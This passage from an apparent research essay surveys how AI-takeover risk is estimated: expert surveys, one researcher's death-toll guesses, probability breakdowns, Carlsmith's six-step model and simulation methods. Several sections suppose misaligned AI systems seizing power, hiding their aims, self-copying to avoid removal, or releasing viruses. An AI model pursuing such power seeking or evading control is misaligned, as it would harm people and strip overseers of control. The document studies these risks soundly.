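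Several AI systems might also hold one another in check, as states do, but whether humans would keep a share of the power is less clear. In a story by the researcher Andrew Critch, which Clarke and Martin include in their comparison, AI systems avoid war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. The division is stable, but the industries inside it use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out. So even if no single AI system wins, a forecaster can't infer a middle outcome in which humans keep some influence.

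Small, weak groups sometimes survive among stronger ones. Native Americans still have land and legal rights in the United States, although the government could easily defeat them. Some people in the majority object to mistreating them, and fighting them would cost more than their remaining resources are worth. Other minorities also have reason to defend them, because a government that stripped one group of its rights might do the same to another. Common laws could protect humans in a similar way if AI systems had varied goals and needed such laws to deal with one another. But if all copies of each company's model shared the same values, the systems might form only a handful of large blocs, which could make treaties among themselves and ignore everyone else. Kokotajlo once put the chance that humans survive by luck under laws shared with misaligned AI systems at about 5%.

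In a separate discussion, Martin described a possible middle outcome. He asked why a network of automated companies that had outgrown human regulation couldn't settle into an equilibrium in which it kept expanding but gave up a small part of its resources to placate its human overseers. He also doubted that governments would do nothing, since they would have AI systems to warn them. He didn't claim that such an equilibrium was likely, but he thought nobody could be nearly certain that it wouldn't happen.

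In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett argued that violent takeover has large downsides and that the usual case for expecting it would also apply to the powerful people and organisations with different values that everybody already lives among. Most of them do not try to seize everything by force, and he expects AI systems to have similar reasons for restraint. Another commenter answered that the Neanderthals died out largely because of *Homo sapiens*, despite the same reasons for restraint.

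Barnett's peaceful future may not be a middle outcome either. He describes AI systems lawfully accumulating almost all the wealth, which would leave humans with a tiny share of total influence. Unlike most people who worry about takeover, he thinks this would not be very bad, provided the AI systems' lives were comparable to ours in richness and moral worth.

### How many people a takeover would kill

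Even if AI systems took all the power, the fate of the people alive at the time could vary enormously. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that about half of them would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. By misaligned, he means that the systems act flagrantly against their developers' intentions. He counts some changes short of ordinary death as deaths, such as rewiring people's brains against their will. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures reflect only his rough weighing of the considerations.

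Greenblatt considers three ways people might die and estimates that industrial expansion is the largest danger. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as they could might boil the oceans, killing people as a side effect. However, keeping people alive in shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and he estimates that the AI systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. A very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough. The wish might come from concern for humans or from the hope of trading with others who care about them, such as alien civilisations.

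He thinks it about 85% likely that AI systems would have at least this slight motive, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that AI systems have the motive and that it is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at 25%, and the chance of extinction from it at 15%.

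People might also die in the takeover itself. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average if expansion did not cause extinction, with a 5% chance that it killed everyone. He notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. An AI system with an overwhelming advantage would have little need to kill, while one that could only just win might release a virus to prevent a counterattack. A takeover that was less likely to succeed could therefore be deadlier if it did. A commenter thought that an AI system might start a nuclear war as the quickest route to power. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

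Finally, AI systems might actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. He considers this unlikely, and puts the chance that it causes many deaths at 8% and the chance that it causes extinction at 4%. Combining the three causes, he puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of people who die is roughly half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

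Greenblatt's critics mostly attacked the step from an AI system caring slightly about humans to humans surviving. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, unless she wants variety. She doesn't spend 1% of her money on apples. In the same way, an AI system might care a little about humans but use every unit of its resources for something it values more. Even a billionth of all reachable resources could be a galaxy, which the system could use for whatever it valued most.

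Suppose an AI system gives human survival a weight of 1 and its other aims a weight of 99. If each extra unit of resources is always worth the same to it, it will spend everything on its other aims. If value instead grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on each aim, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the same weights will lead it to spend exactly 1% on humans. That is ten million times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks is enough.

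Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He thinks many people have this attitude and would not exterminate an alien species to gain one more galaxy. His critic agreed that people often behave this way but doubted that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning would. The critic added that slight caring might do harm as well as good. An AI system that cared a little about Earth might want to restore its ecosystems or make it beautiful, and might remove the people to do so.

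Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements over these numbers should change what people do about AI, because the survivors of a takeover would still have lost their power over the future. Nearly all of these futures lie at the same extreme in terms of human control, but their death tolls range from almost none to extinction. Futures without a completed takeover vary as well, since failed attempts could also kill many people. If an AI system released a virus that killed a billion people before engineers shut it down, a forecaster who counted only completed takeovers would record no takeover.

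## Estimates from expert judgement

Greenblatt's death tolls are one researcher's guesses, and most published estimates of AI risk also rest on personal judgement. A few surveys and individuals have distinguished more outcomes than yes or no, and their answers show how much an estimate can change when only the definition changes.

### Five grades of outcome

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. In one question, respondents assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five descriptions of the long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less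 neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey's example of an extremely bad effect is human extinction.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave 20% to a neutral outcome, 10% to an on balance bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. It also reports on another team's 2019 survey, which used the same scale and found medians of 16%, 10% and 2%. The median for extremely bad was back at 5% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and remained there in 2023. The dip in 2019 may not reflect a change in respondents' views, because the other team had reworded many of the questions.

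The 2019 average depends heavily on which outcomes count as bad. Respondents gave a mean probability of 7% to "extremely bad" and 16% to "on balance bad", so the total is 7% if only the worst grade counts and 23% if both do. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

A set of medians is not necessarily a probability distribution over outcomes. The five medians from 2016 total only 80%, although each respondent's answers had to total 100%, because the median answer for each grade of outcome can come from a different person.

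*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports how each respondent divided the 100%. About 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave 5% or more to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave 5% or more to extremely good ones. The wide spread in the combined results therefore arises partly because many individual researchers are unsure which extreme to expect, and not only because researchers disagree with each other.

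But the scale measures how good the future is, not who controls it. A respondent who expects AI systems to take over and govern kindly could count that future as "extremely good". Another could count a permanent loss of influence that leaves everyone fed and housed as "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Converting the five grades into degrees of lost control would require knowing what each respondent had in mind.

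### The same researchers, asked about one event

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who received this question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean for extremely bad outcomes on the five-grade scale was lower, at 9%.

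That gap is odd, because the five-grade question assumes that very capable machines will arrive, which ought to raise its figure. The single-event question's mention of disempowerment may explain some of the gap, since a respondent might not class a future without deaths as extremely bad. Presentation may matter too, because the single-event question describes only a catastrophe, while the five-grade question lists it beside four alternatives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticised the single-event question for framing that promotes the idea of an existential threat.

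Another version of the question asks only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. This event can't be more likely than the general one, which includes it. But in both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the general one. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, though one person couldn't coherently hold both estimates. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

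The latest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found a higher median for the general wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three wordings and 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. About a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

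The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean before the talks was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40–60% band. The Harvard survey adapted AI Impacts' question, adding the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis and offering bands instead of a free answer, but according to its report, the audience's self-selection is one likely reason for the difference. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

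### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The participants included experts on each risk and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

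The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the level of risk by a factor of six to eight, but they roughly agreed on how much of the catastrophe risk was extinction risk: a quarter for the experts and a little under a fifth for the superforecasters. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that both groups thought most AI catastrophes large enough to kill a tenth of humanity would stop well short of killing everyone. This is evidence against outcomes clustering at the extremes when the loss is measured in lives. It is little evidence about influence, since the survivors might have kept all their power or lost it.

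FRI has since asked a new panel about a catastrophe of the same size. The results, from late spring 2026, appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

When FRI told participants to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups' figures roughly doubled. The causes they suggested included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and an AI system that turned on humanity. One of the less worried participants thought that human decisions would probably drive any disaster on this scale, with AI in a supporting role. Much of the 5% may therefore come from disasters that aren't takeovers, and the figure also excludes takeovers that kill few people.

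In a separate study, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent weeks examining one another's reasons. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. FRI then asked about the next thousand years and broadened the event to include a severe and lasting fall in human wellbeing. The medians rose to about 40% and 30%. Because the period was also longer, it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the broader definition, but the two groups disagreed mainly about how quickly harm would come and what form it would take.

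### One person's breakdown

Comparisons between surveys always mix a change of question with a change of respondents. Separate answers from one person avoid half of this problem.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a set of probabilities in 2023 because people kept misreading the single figures he gave in interviews. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period at 46%. By powerful AI he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete. He also divided the 20% by cause, so his estimates can be split into five outcomes that don't overlap.

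| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly worse, for example under a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The split of the takeovers is approximate because Christiano's figure for deaths covers only the first ten years. Even so, a journalist could truthfully have reported his P(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%.

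His 22% consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for systems that those systems build later. His figure also depends on what people do. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%, although he doubted that "no effort" described a clear situation. His estimates may have changed since then. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

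The next table sets his answers beside those of the panels.

| Respondents | Narrower event | Broader event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2019, mean | Extremely bad outcome: 7% | Bad or extremely bad outcome: 23% | 3.3 |
| FRI's experts in 2022, median | Extinction: 3% | Over 10% of people die: 12% | 4.0 |
| FRI's superforecasters in 2022, median | Extinction: 0.38% | Over 10% of people die: 2.13% | 5.6 |
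| Christiano in 2023 | Takeover and most people die: 11% | Irreversibly worse future: 46% | 4.2 |

A threefold to sixfold change is about as large as many of the expert disagreements that attract attention. It doesn't explain all of them, since FRI's two groups answered identical questions and still differed by as much.

### Sorting by scenario

Outcomes can also be divided by how they come about. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system that seizes control, many systems that gradually gain influence, a slow drift towards goals that are easy to measure, war, and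 deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario was clearly the most likely.

Such answers are hard to add up because scenarios can overlap. If AI systems that seek influence provoke a war, a respondent could count the result under influence-seeking AI or under war. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* acknowledges the difficulty and calls its results only "signposts" to what people find plausible. Degrees of loss avoid this problem because each outcome can belong to only one degree.

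Scenario surveys can measure how bad a harm would be separately from how much it worries people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks, rated the severity and likelihood of those they knew about, and each chose three top concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, listed as one risk, ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Overreliance is close to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a survey that measured severity alone would have ranked the combined risk near the bottom.

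In 2023 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak proposed five possible worlds that AI could lead to. In one, AI progress stalls. In two others, AI changes society about as much as earlier technologies did, for better or for worse. In the remaining two, it transforms civilisation completely and either looks after people or destroys them. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, turned the list into a question. The list ranks the worlds by welfare, so a civilisation run by benevolent machines counts as a good world, although humans in it might decide nothing of importance. Forecasters also have little to gain from correctly predicting the worst world, because they would not survive to benefit.

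Readers easily mistake what the numbers in these surveys refer to. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). LEAP described several possible states of AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the first report presented as the probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

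An expert's forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ greatly from her probability of a transformed world. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of a world so transformed that 95% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 90% chance of a more ordinary world in which 15% will choose it anyway. Her forecast should be 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%, not 10%. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* similarly misreported AI Impacts' 2016 survey, saying that 5% of the experts had predicted an extreme catastrophe when the median expert had given one a 5% chance.

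### How to ask for a distribution

The simplest method is to ask experts about a series of nested thresholds. An interviewer might ask for the chance that by 2100 humans have permanently lost at least a tenth of their influence, then at least half, then at least nine tenths. If the answers are 30%, 15% and 8%, subtraction gives a 70% chance of losing less than a tenth, a 15% chance of losing between a tenth and a half, and a 7% chance of losing between a half and nine tenths, which leaves the 8% chance of a larger loss. Each answer is the probability of a yes-or-no event, so experts make the same kind of judgement as they do under the binary framing.

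In the other common method, the interviewer fixes a probability and asks for the matching level, which statisticians call a quantile. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method for dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030.

Quantiles work better for estimating dates than for estimating losses of control. The expert in the example thinks it 70% likely that humans lose little or nothing, so her median and 60% quantile for the loss are both close to zero. Asking for a low, a middle and a high estimate in a survey might therefore reveal almost nothing about the losses she fears. It would be better to ask first for the chance of any serious loss, and then for quantiles assuming one occurs.

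Asking for the probability of an event by a given year should produce the same curve as asking for the year by which it reaches a given probability, but people often answer the two questions differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared the timelines that a group of researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. The change was statistically significant when the questions asked for probabilities (*p* = 0.03) but not when they asked for years (*p* = 0.86). Answers also depend on how the event is defined. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation to be automatable only by 2098.

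The list of categories can also influence answers. People who divide 100% among several categories tend towards equal shares, which psychologists call partition dependence. Experts will probably give disaster a higher total if the form has one category for safety and four for different disasters than if it has one for safety and one for disaster. An interviewer can test for this by giving half the experts a different set of categories.

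Coherence checks catch some of the remaining errors. The probability of a larger loss can't exceed that of a smaller one, and the probability of an event by 2050 can't exceed its probability by 2100. Dividing one answer by another is a subtler check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put his P(doom) at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If doom includes extinction, then extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his P(doom). One reader, whose own P(doom) was about 60%, found that share far too high and pointed out that Christiano's figures imply less than 43%. Buterin's two numbers are consistent, but dividing them reveals a belief he may not have noticed he held, and he can now decide whether he agrees with it.

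### Combining several experts

Researchers who survey many people for distributions have to combine them, and the method they use can change the shape of the result. For example, an optimist might be sure that humans will lose between 0% and 40% of their influence, with 20% most likely, while a pessimist is equally sure that the loss will be between 60% and 100%, with 80% most likely. In each distribution, the probability peaks at the most likely figure and falls in a straight line on either side.

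| Influence lost | Optimist | Pessimist | Average of the probabilities | Average of the quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 20–40% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 40–60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 60–80% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80–100% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a bimodal distribution, with peaks at 20% and 80% and nothing in the middle, although neither expert's own distribution is bimodal. The two peaks result from the experts' disagreement and aren't evidence that either of them believes partial losses are unstable.

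Averaging the quantiles takes the midpoint between the two experts' medians, which is 50%, and does the same for every other quantile. The result has a single peak at 50% and puts three quarters of its probability in a range that both experts consider impossible. The average loss is 50% under either method, but the chance of losing at least 80% is zero when the quantiles are averaged and a quarter under the other method. A pooled curve is therefore a poor guide to whether outcomes cluster at the extremes. The individual answers are more informative, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* plotted a random 800 of them.

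The choice of pooling method also affects single probabilities. If one expert gives a takeover a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 10, which gives a pooled probability of about 9%. Choosing between a mean and a median has a similar effect in real surveys. For AI Impacts' 2023 question, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

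### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise existential risk probabilities, think governments should not act on any of these figures. Forecasters have no similar past events or adequate theory to draw on, so they have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this is enough to justify government restrictions on what people may do, because citizens are owed reasons they can examine for themselves, and they can't examine an expert's intuition.

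Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. Even if the first is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second will then look like the better forecaster. For a unique event such as an AI takeover, there isn't even a set of 100 similar events to test forecasters on. The experts and superforecasters in FRI's tournament had months to exchange arguments and ended almost as far apart as they began, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts.

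A detailed distribution over outcomes is at least as open to this objection as a single number, and it may look more scientific than it is. Christiano said that only his 15% figure, for takeover by AI systems that humans build, had much to do with his work. He had thought about the others only in passing, and he advised readers not to defer to any of his figures. He also said that his answer to the same question might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The difference between his 22% for takeover and his 20% for mass death is meaningless when his answers vary that much.

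The ratio between an expert's estimates may be steadier than the estimates themselves. If Christiano's figures all rise by the same proportion on his gloomier days, his probability of an irreversibly worse future will stay at about twice his probability of takeover, even though neither figure is reliable. Readers could infer from that ratio that he thinks the future could also be ruined without an AI takeover. A survey could test whether ratios are in fact steadier by asking the same experts again after a few months.

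More detailed estimates also help people see what they disagree about. One reader of Christiano's list put the chance of an irreversibly worse future at 80–90% and had assumed that Christiano's estimate was nearer to 20% than to 50%. When he saw that it was 46%, he wrote that they were closer than he had thought. He had probably been comparing his own figure for a ruined future with Christiano's figure for takeover. Much of their apparent disagreement disappeared, though neither man had new evidence about AI to support his estimate.

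The extra detail in a distribution is useful for understanding what experts think, but much less useful for establishing what is true. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy still holds, because a legislator who would be wrong to rely on one expert's 10% estimate would also be wrong to rely on that expert's distribution. She could still compare her advisers' distributions to learn whether they disagree about the odds of a takeover or about what would follow from one, and then ask for their reasons on that point.

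Forecasters can also allow for their own ignorance. Another researcher who replied to Christiano gave a 24% chance of takeover, a 31% chance of doom (including takeover), and a 36% chance that things turn out fine. He assigned the remaining 33% to futures that fitted none of his categories. If all of those futures were unforeseen kinds of takeover, his takeover estimate would rise to 57%. He noticed that his numbers were close to Christiano's but did not take this as confirmation. He guessed that explicit probabilities in this field carry so little information that similar ones are easy to produce.

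## Estimates from causal models and simulation

An expert who gives a single probability of AI takeover has to weigh the technology, the companies, the governments and the aims of AI systems all at once. She can instead break the future into steps, estimate the probability of each and calculate the overall probability. She still relies on judgement, but other people can see which steps she thinks unlikely and replace the numbers they disagree with. She can also record where a chain of events might stop, which she needs to build a distribution over outcomes.

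### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. The paper estimates how likely six things are by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones have happened.

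| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Futures that get this far, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 6,500 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 5,200 |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 2,080 |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1,352 |
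| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | 541 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 514 |

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He called his numbers unstable, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%, so the original numbers are more useful as a worked example than as a current forecast. Someone who now considers the first step certain and keeps the other five probabilities would get 7.9%.

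The headline figure of 5% counts only the catastrophes in the last row. In 13.5% of the futures, AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. This group includes the 5.4% of all futures in which nearly everyone also loses their power, and the 8.1% in which people keep at least some. The futures in that 8.1% outnumber the catastrophes, but the headline figure groups them with futures where nothing goes wrong.

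Carlsmith describes two ways a future could end like this. People might contain the systems and correct the problem, perhaps after a scare that leads to worldwide bans. Or they might have to share power with a system they can't get rid of, for instance because it has made too many copies of itself. He doubts this arrangement would last, because a system that has seized some power probably has reason to seize more.

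The 8.1% is not quite a probability of partial disempowerment, because the fourth step measures financial damage and power enters only at the fifth. An attack that cost $2 trillion but left every institution intact would cause no lasting loss of influence. A takeover might also skip the fourth step if AI systems gained power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without doing much damage. In a comment on *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software, a researcher reported that workshop participants had found the $1 trillion stage an awkward fit for some scenarios. Carlsmith acknowledges that some catastrophes don't fit his six steps, and would add a percentage point or two for them.

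A model can show partial losses only if it has a step at which they could occur. Carlsmith's appendix shortens the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but because this version goes straight from building unsafe systems to catastrophe, readers can't use it to calculate the 8.1% probability of a partial loss.

### From a chain to a curve

To turn the six steps into an outcome distribution, a forecaster must also estimate how much people lose at each point where the chain can stop. Suppose she measures the share of human influence that is permanently lost, and assumes it is zero if the chain stops before the fourth step. If the chain stops after a trillion-dollar failure, she gives a 50% chance that people correct the problem completely and a 50% chance that they end up sharing power, with a loss equally likely to be anywhere from 10%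 to 90%. If nearly everyone is disempowered, she puts the loss between 90% and 100%.

She can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities by generating a large number of random examples:

1. Draw a probability for each step from the range she finds plausible, such as 50% to 80% for the first.
2. Follow the chain. At each step, pick a random number between 0 and 1, continue if it is below that step's probability, and stop if it isn't.
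3. Draw a loss from the range for the point where the chain stopped.
4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the losses by size.

The height of the exceedance curve at *x* is the fraction of runs with a loss of at least *x*. If her ranges average to Carlsmith's figures and she draws a value from each range independently, the results will be close to these.

| Influence permanently lost | Probability of at least this much loss |
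|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| 70% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 5.4% |

The upper rows depend heavily on her invented assumptions about severity. If people fully corrected 90% of trillion-dollar failures instead of half, the chance of losing at least 50% would fall from 7.4% to 5.8%.

With 10,000 runs, the typical random error in the bottom row is about 0.2 percentage points, and a million runs would reduce it to 0.02. Extra runs don't correct a mistaken input. In an example this simple, she could also work out the whole table with a calculator. Drawing the probabilities from ranges doesn't change the table, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Simulation becomes useful when there are many branches or when the inputs depend on one another.

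### When the steps depend on one another

For any two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*,

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E means the average and cov, the covariance, is positive if *x* and *y* tend to be high together. A forecaster who multiplies averages leaves out the last term.

Suppose that making AI systems safe is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. The difficulty affects three of Carlsmith's steps. The figures for each case are invented, but their averages match his.

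| Step | If safety is easy | If safety is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Unsafe systems are much easier to build | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 4. They do over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 5. Nearly everyone is disempowered | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The chance of all three steps is 2.0% if safety is easy and 28.8% if it is hard, which averages 15.4%. Multiplying the three steps' average probabilities gives 10.4%. The next table also includes the first two steps.

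| Outcome | Multiplying the averages | Allowing for the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Nearly everyone disempowered | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage, but people keep some power | 8.1% | 7.1% |

The shared cause makes the worst outcome about 50% more likely and the middle outcome less likely. If the same hidden fact affects several steps, a chain that gets past one of them will probably get past the rest, so more of the probability lies at the extremes.

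Carlsmith's method can in principle account for dependence between steps, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In the example, someone who learned that AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage should conclude that safety was probably hard, and raise the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 53%. Carlsmith warns that people find it difficult to imagine updating this way. The workshop participants had the same trouble with his fourth step, which has to cover worlds where safe AI systems are already helping with defence, where earlier accidents have made everyone more cautious, and where a dangerous system appears without warning.

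Dependence between steps can also reduce the risk of the worst outcome. AI systems that misbehave early and openly might be more likely to do $1 trillion of damage, but people would also be more prepared to stop them. Suppose the probabilities of the fourth and fifth steps are 80% and 20% for such systems, and 50% and 60% for systems that hide their aims. If both kinds are equally likely, the chance of near-total disempowerment falls from 5.4% to 4.8%, and the chance of the middle outcome rises from 8.1% to 8.7%.

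The effect can be much larger when a forecaster adds up losses across many places. Suppose ten regions each have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems. In one version, the regions are independent. In the other, they all buy AI from the same company, whose models have a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Each region then has a 55% chance of losing control if the flaw exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is still 10%.

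| Regions that lose control | Independent regions | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 46% |
| At least five | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster who estimated every region's risk correctly but assumed the risks were independent would underestimate the chance of losing half the regions by a factor of about 45.

A Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by arrows, can represent this kind of dependence. The probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that forecasters can also update such a network as test results and incidents come in. The disadvantage is that a network can need many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and the paper points out that well-calibrated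 estimates are hard to get from experts.

### Distributions over a single probability

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* comes from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project and uses the modelling software Analytica. Users enter their own values for Carlsmith's six steps and compare them with those of researchers who reviewed his report at the request of Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked. The reviewers' median probability of existential catastrophe is about 9%. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong.

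The software fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step, draws at random from each distribution and multiplies the results. It can then plot an exceedance curve, which shows that about 10% of experts would put the probability of catastrophe above 17% and about 5% would put it above 27%. As in other charts of expert disagreement, the horizontal axis shows the probability of one event, not how much people would lose. Carlsmith's own sensitivity test also gives a range of probabilities for one event, from about 1% to about 40%, using low and high estimates for the steps.

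A wide spread of probabilities can also give a misleading impression of the size of the risk. When users of the software make Carlsmith's inputs more uncertain, the median result drops from 5% to about 0.75%. Froolow, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had earlier made a similar calculation and found that the risk appeared to fall.

If a catastrophe requires two independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the catastrophe has a 25% chance. Now suppose that the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The median is only 9%, but the mean is still 25%, which is the actual chance of the catastrophe.

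The median can also rise. Suppose that a catastrophe will happen unless people solve two independent problems, each with a 50% chance of success, so the risk is 75%. If the chance of solving each problem is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the median risk rises to 91% while the mean stays at 75%. So extra uncertainty seems to make the world safer or more dangerous depending on whether the steps in the argument are things that must go wrong or things that must go right.

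*A model based approach to AI existential risk* contrasts this with estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Those estimates also multiply several uncertain numbers, but there the spread matters because it makes it much more likely that we are alone. The amount of influence people will lose is a fact about the world, like the number of civilisations, so the spread in an outcome distribution matters too.

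Few written arguments about AI risk have been turned into models, partly because of the work involved. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that Carlsmith spent months on his model, and describes an attempt to automate the process. If this worked, forecasters could compare models with different steps, instead of entering different numbers into the same six steps.

### Methods from engineering

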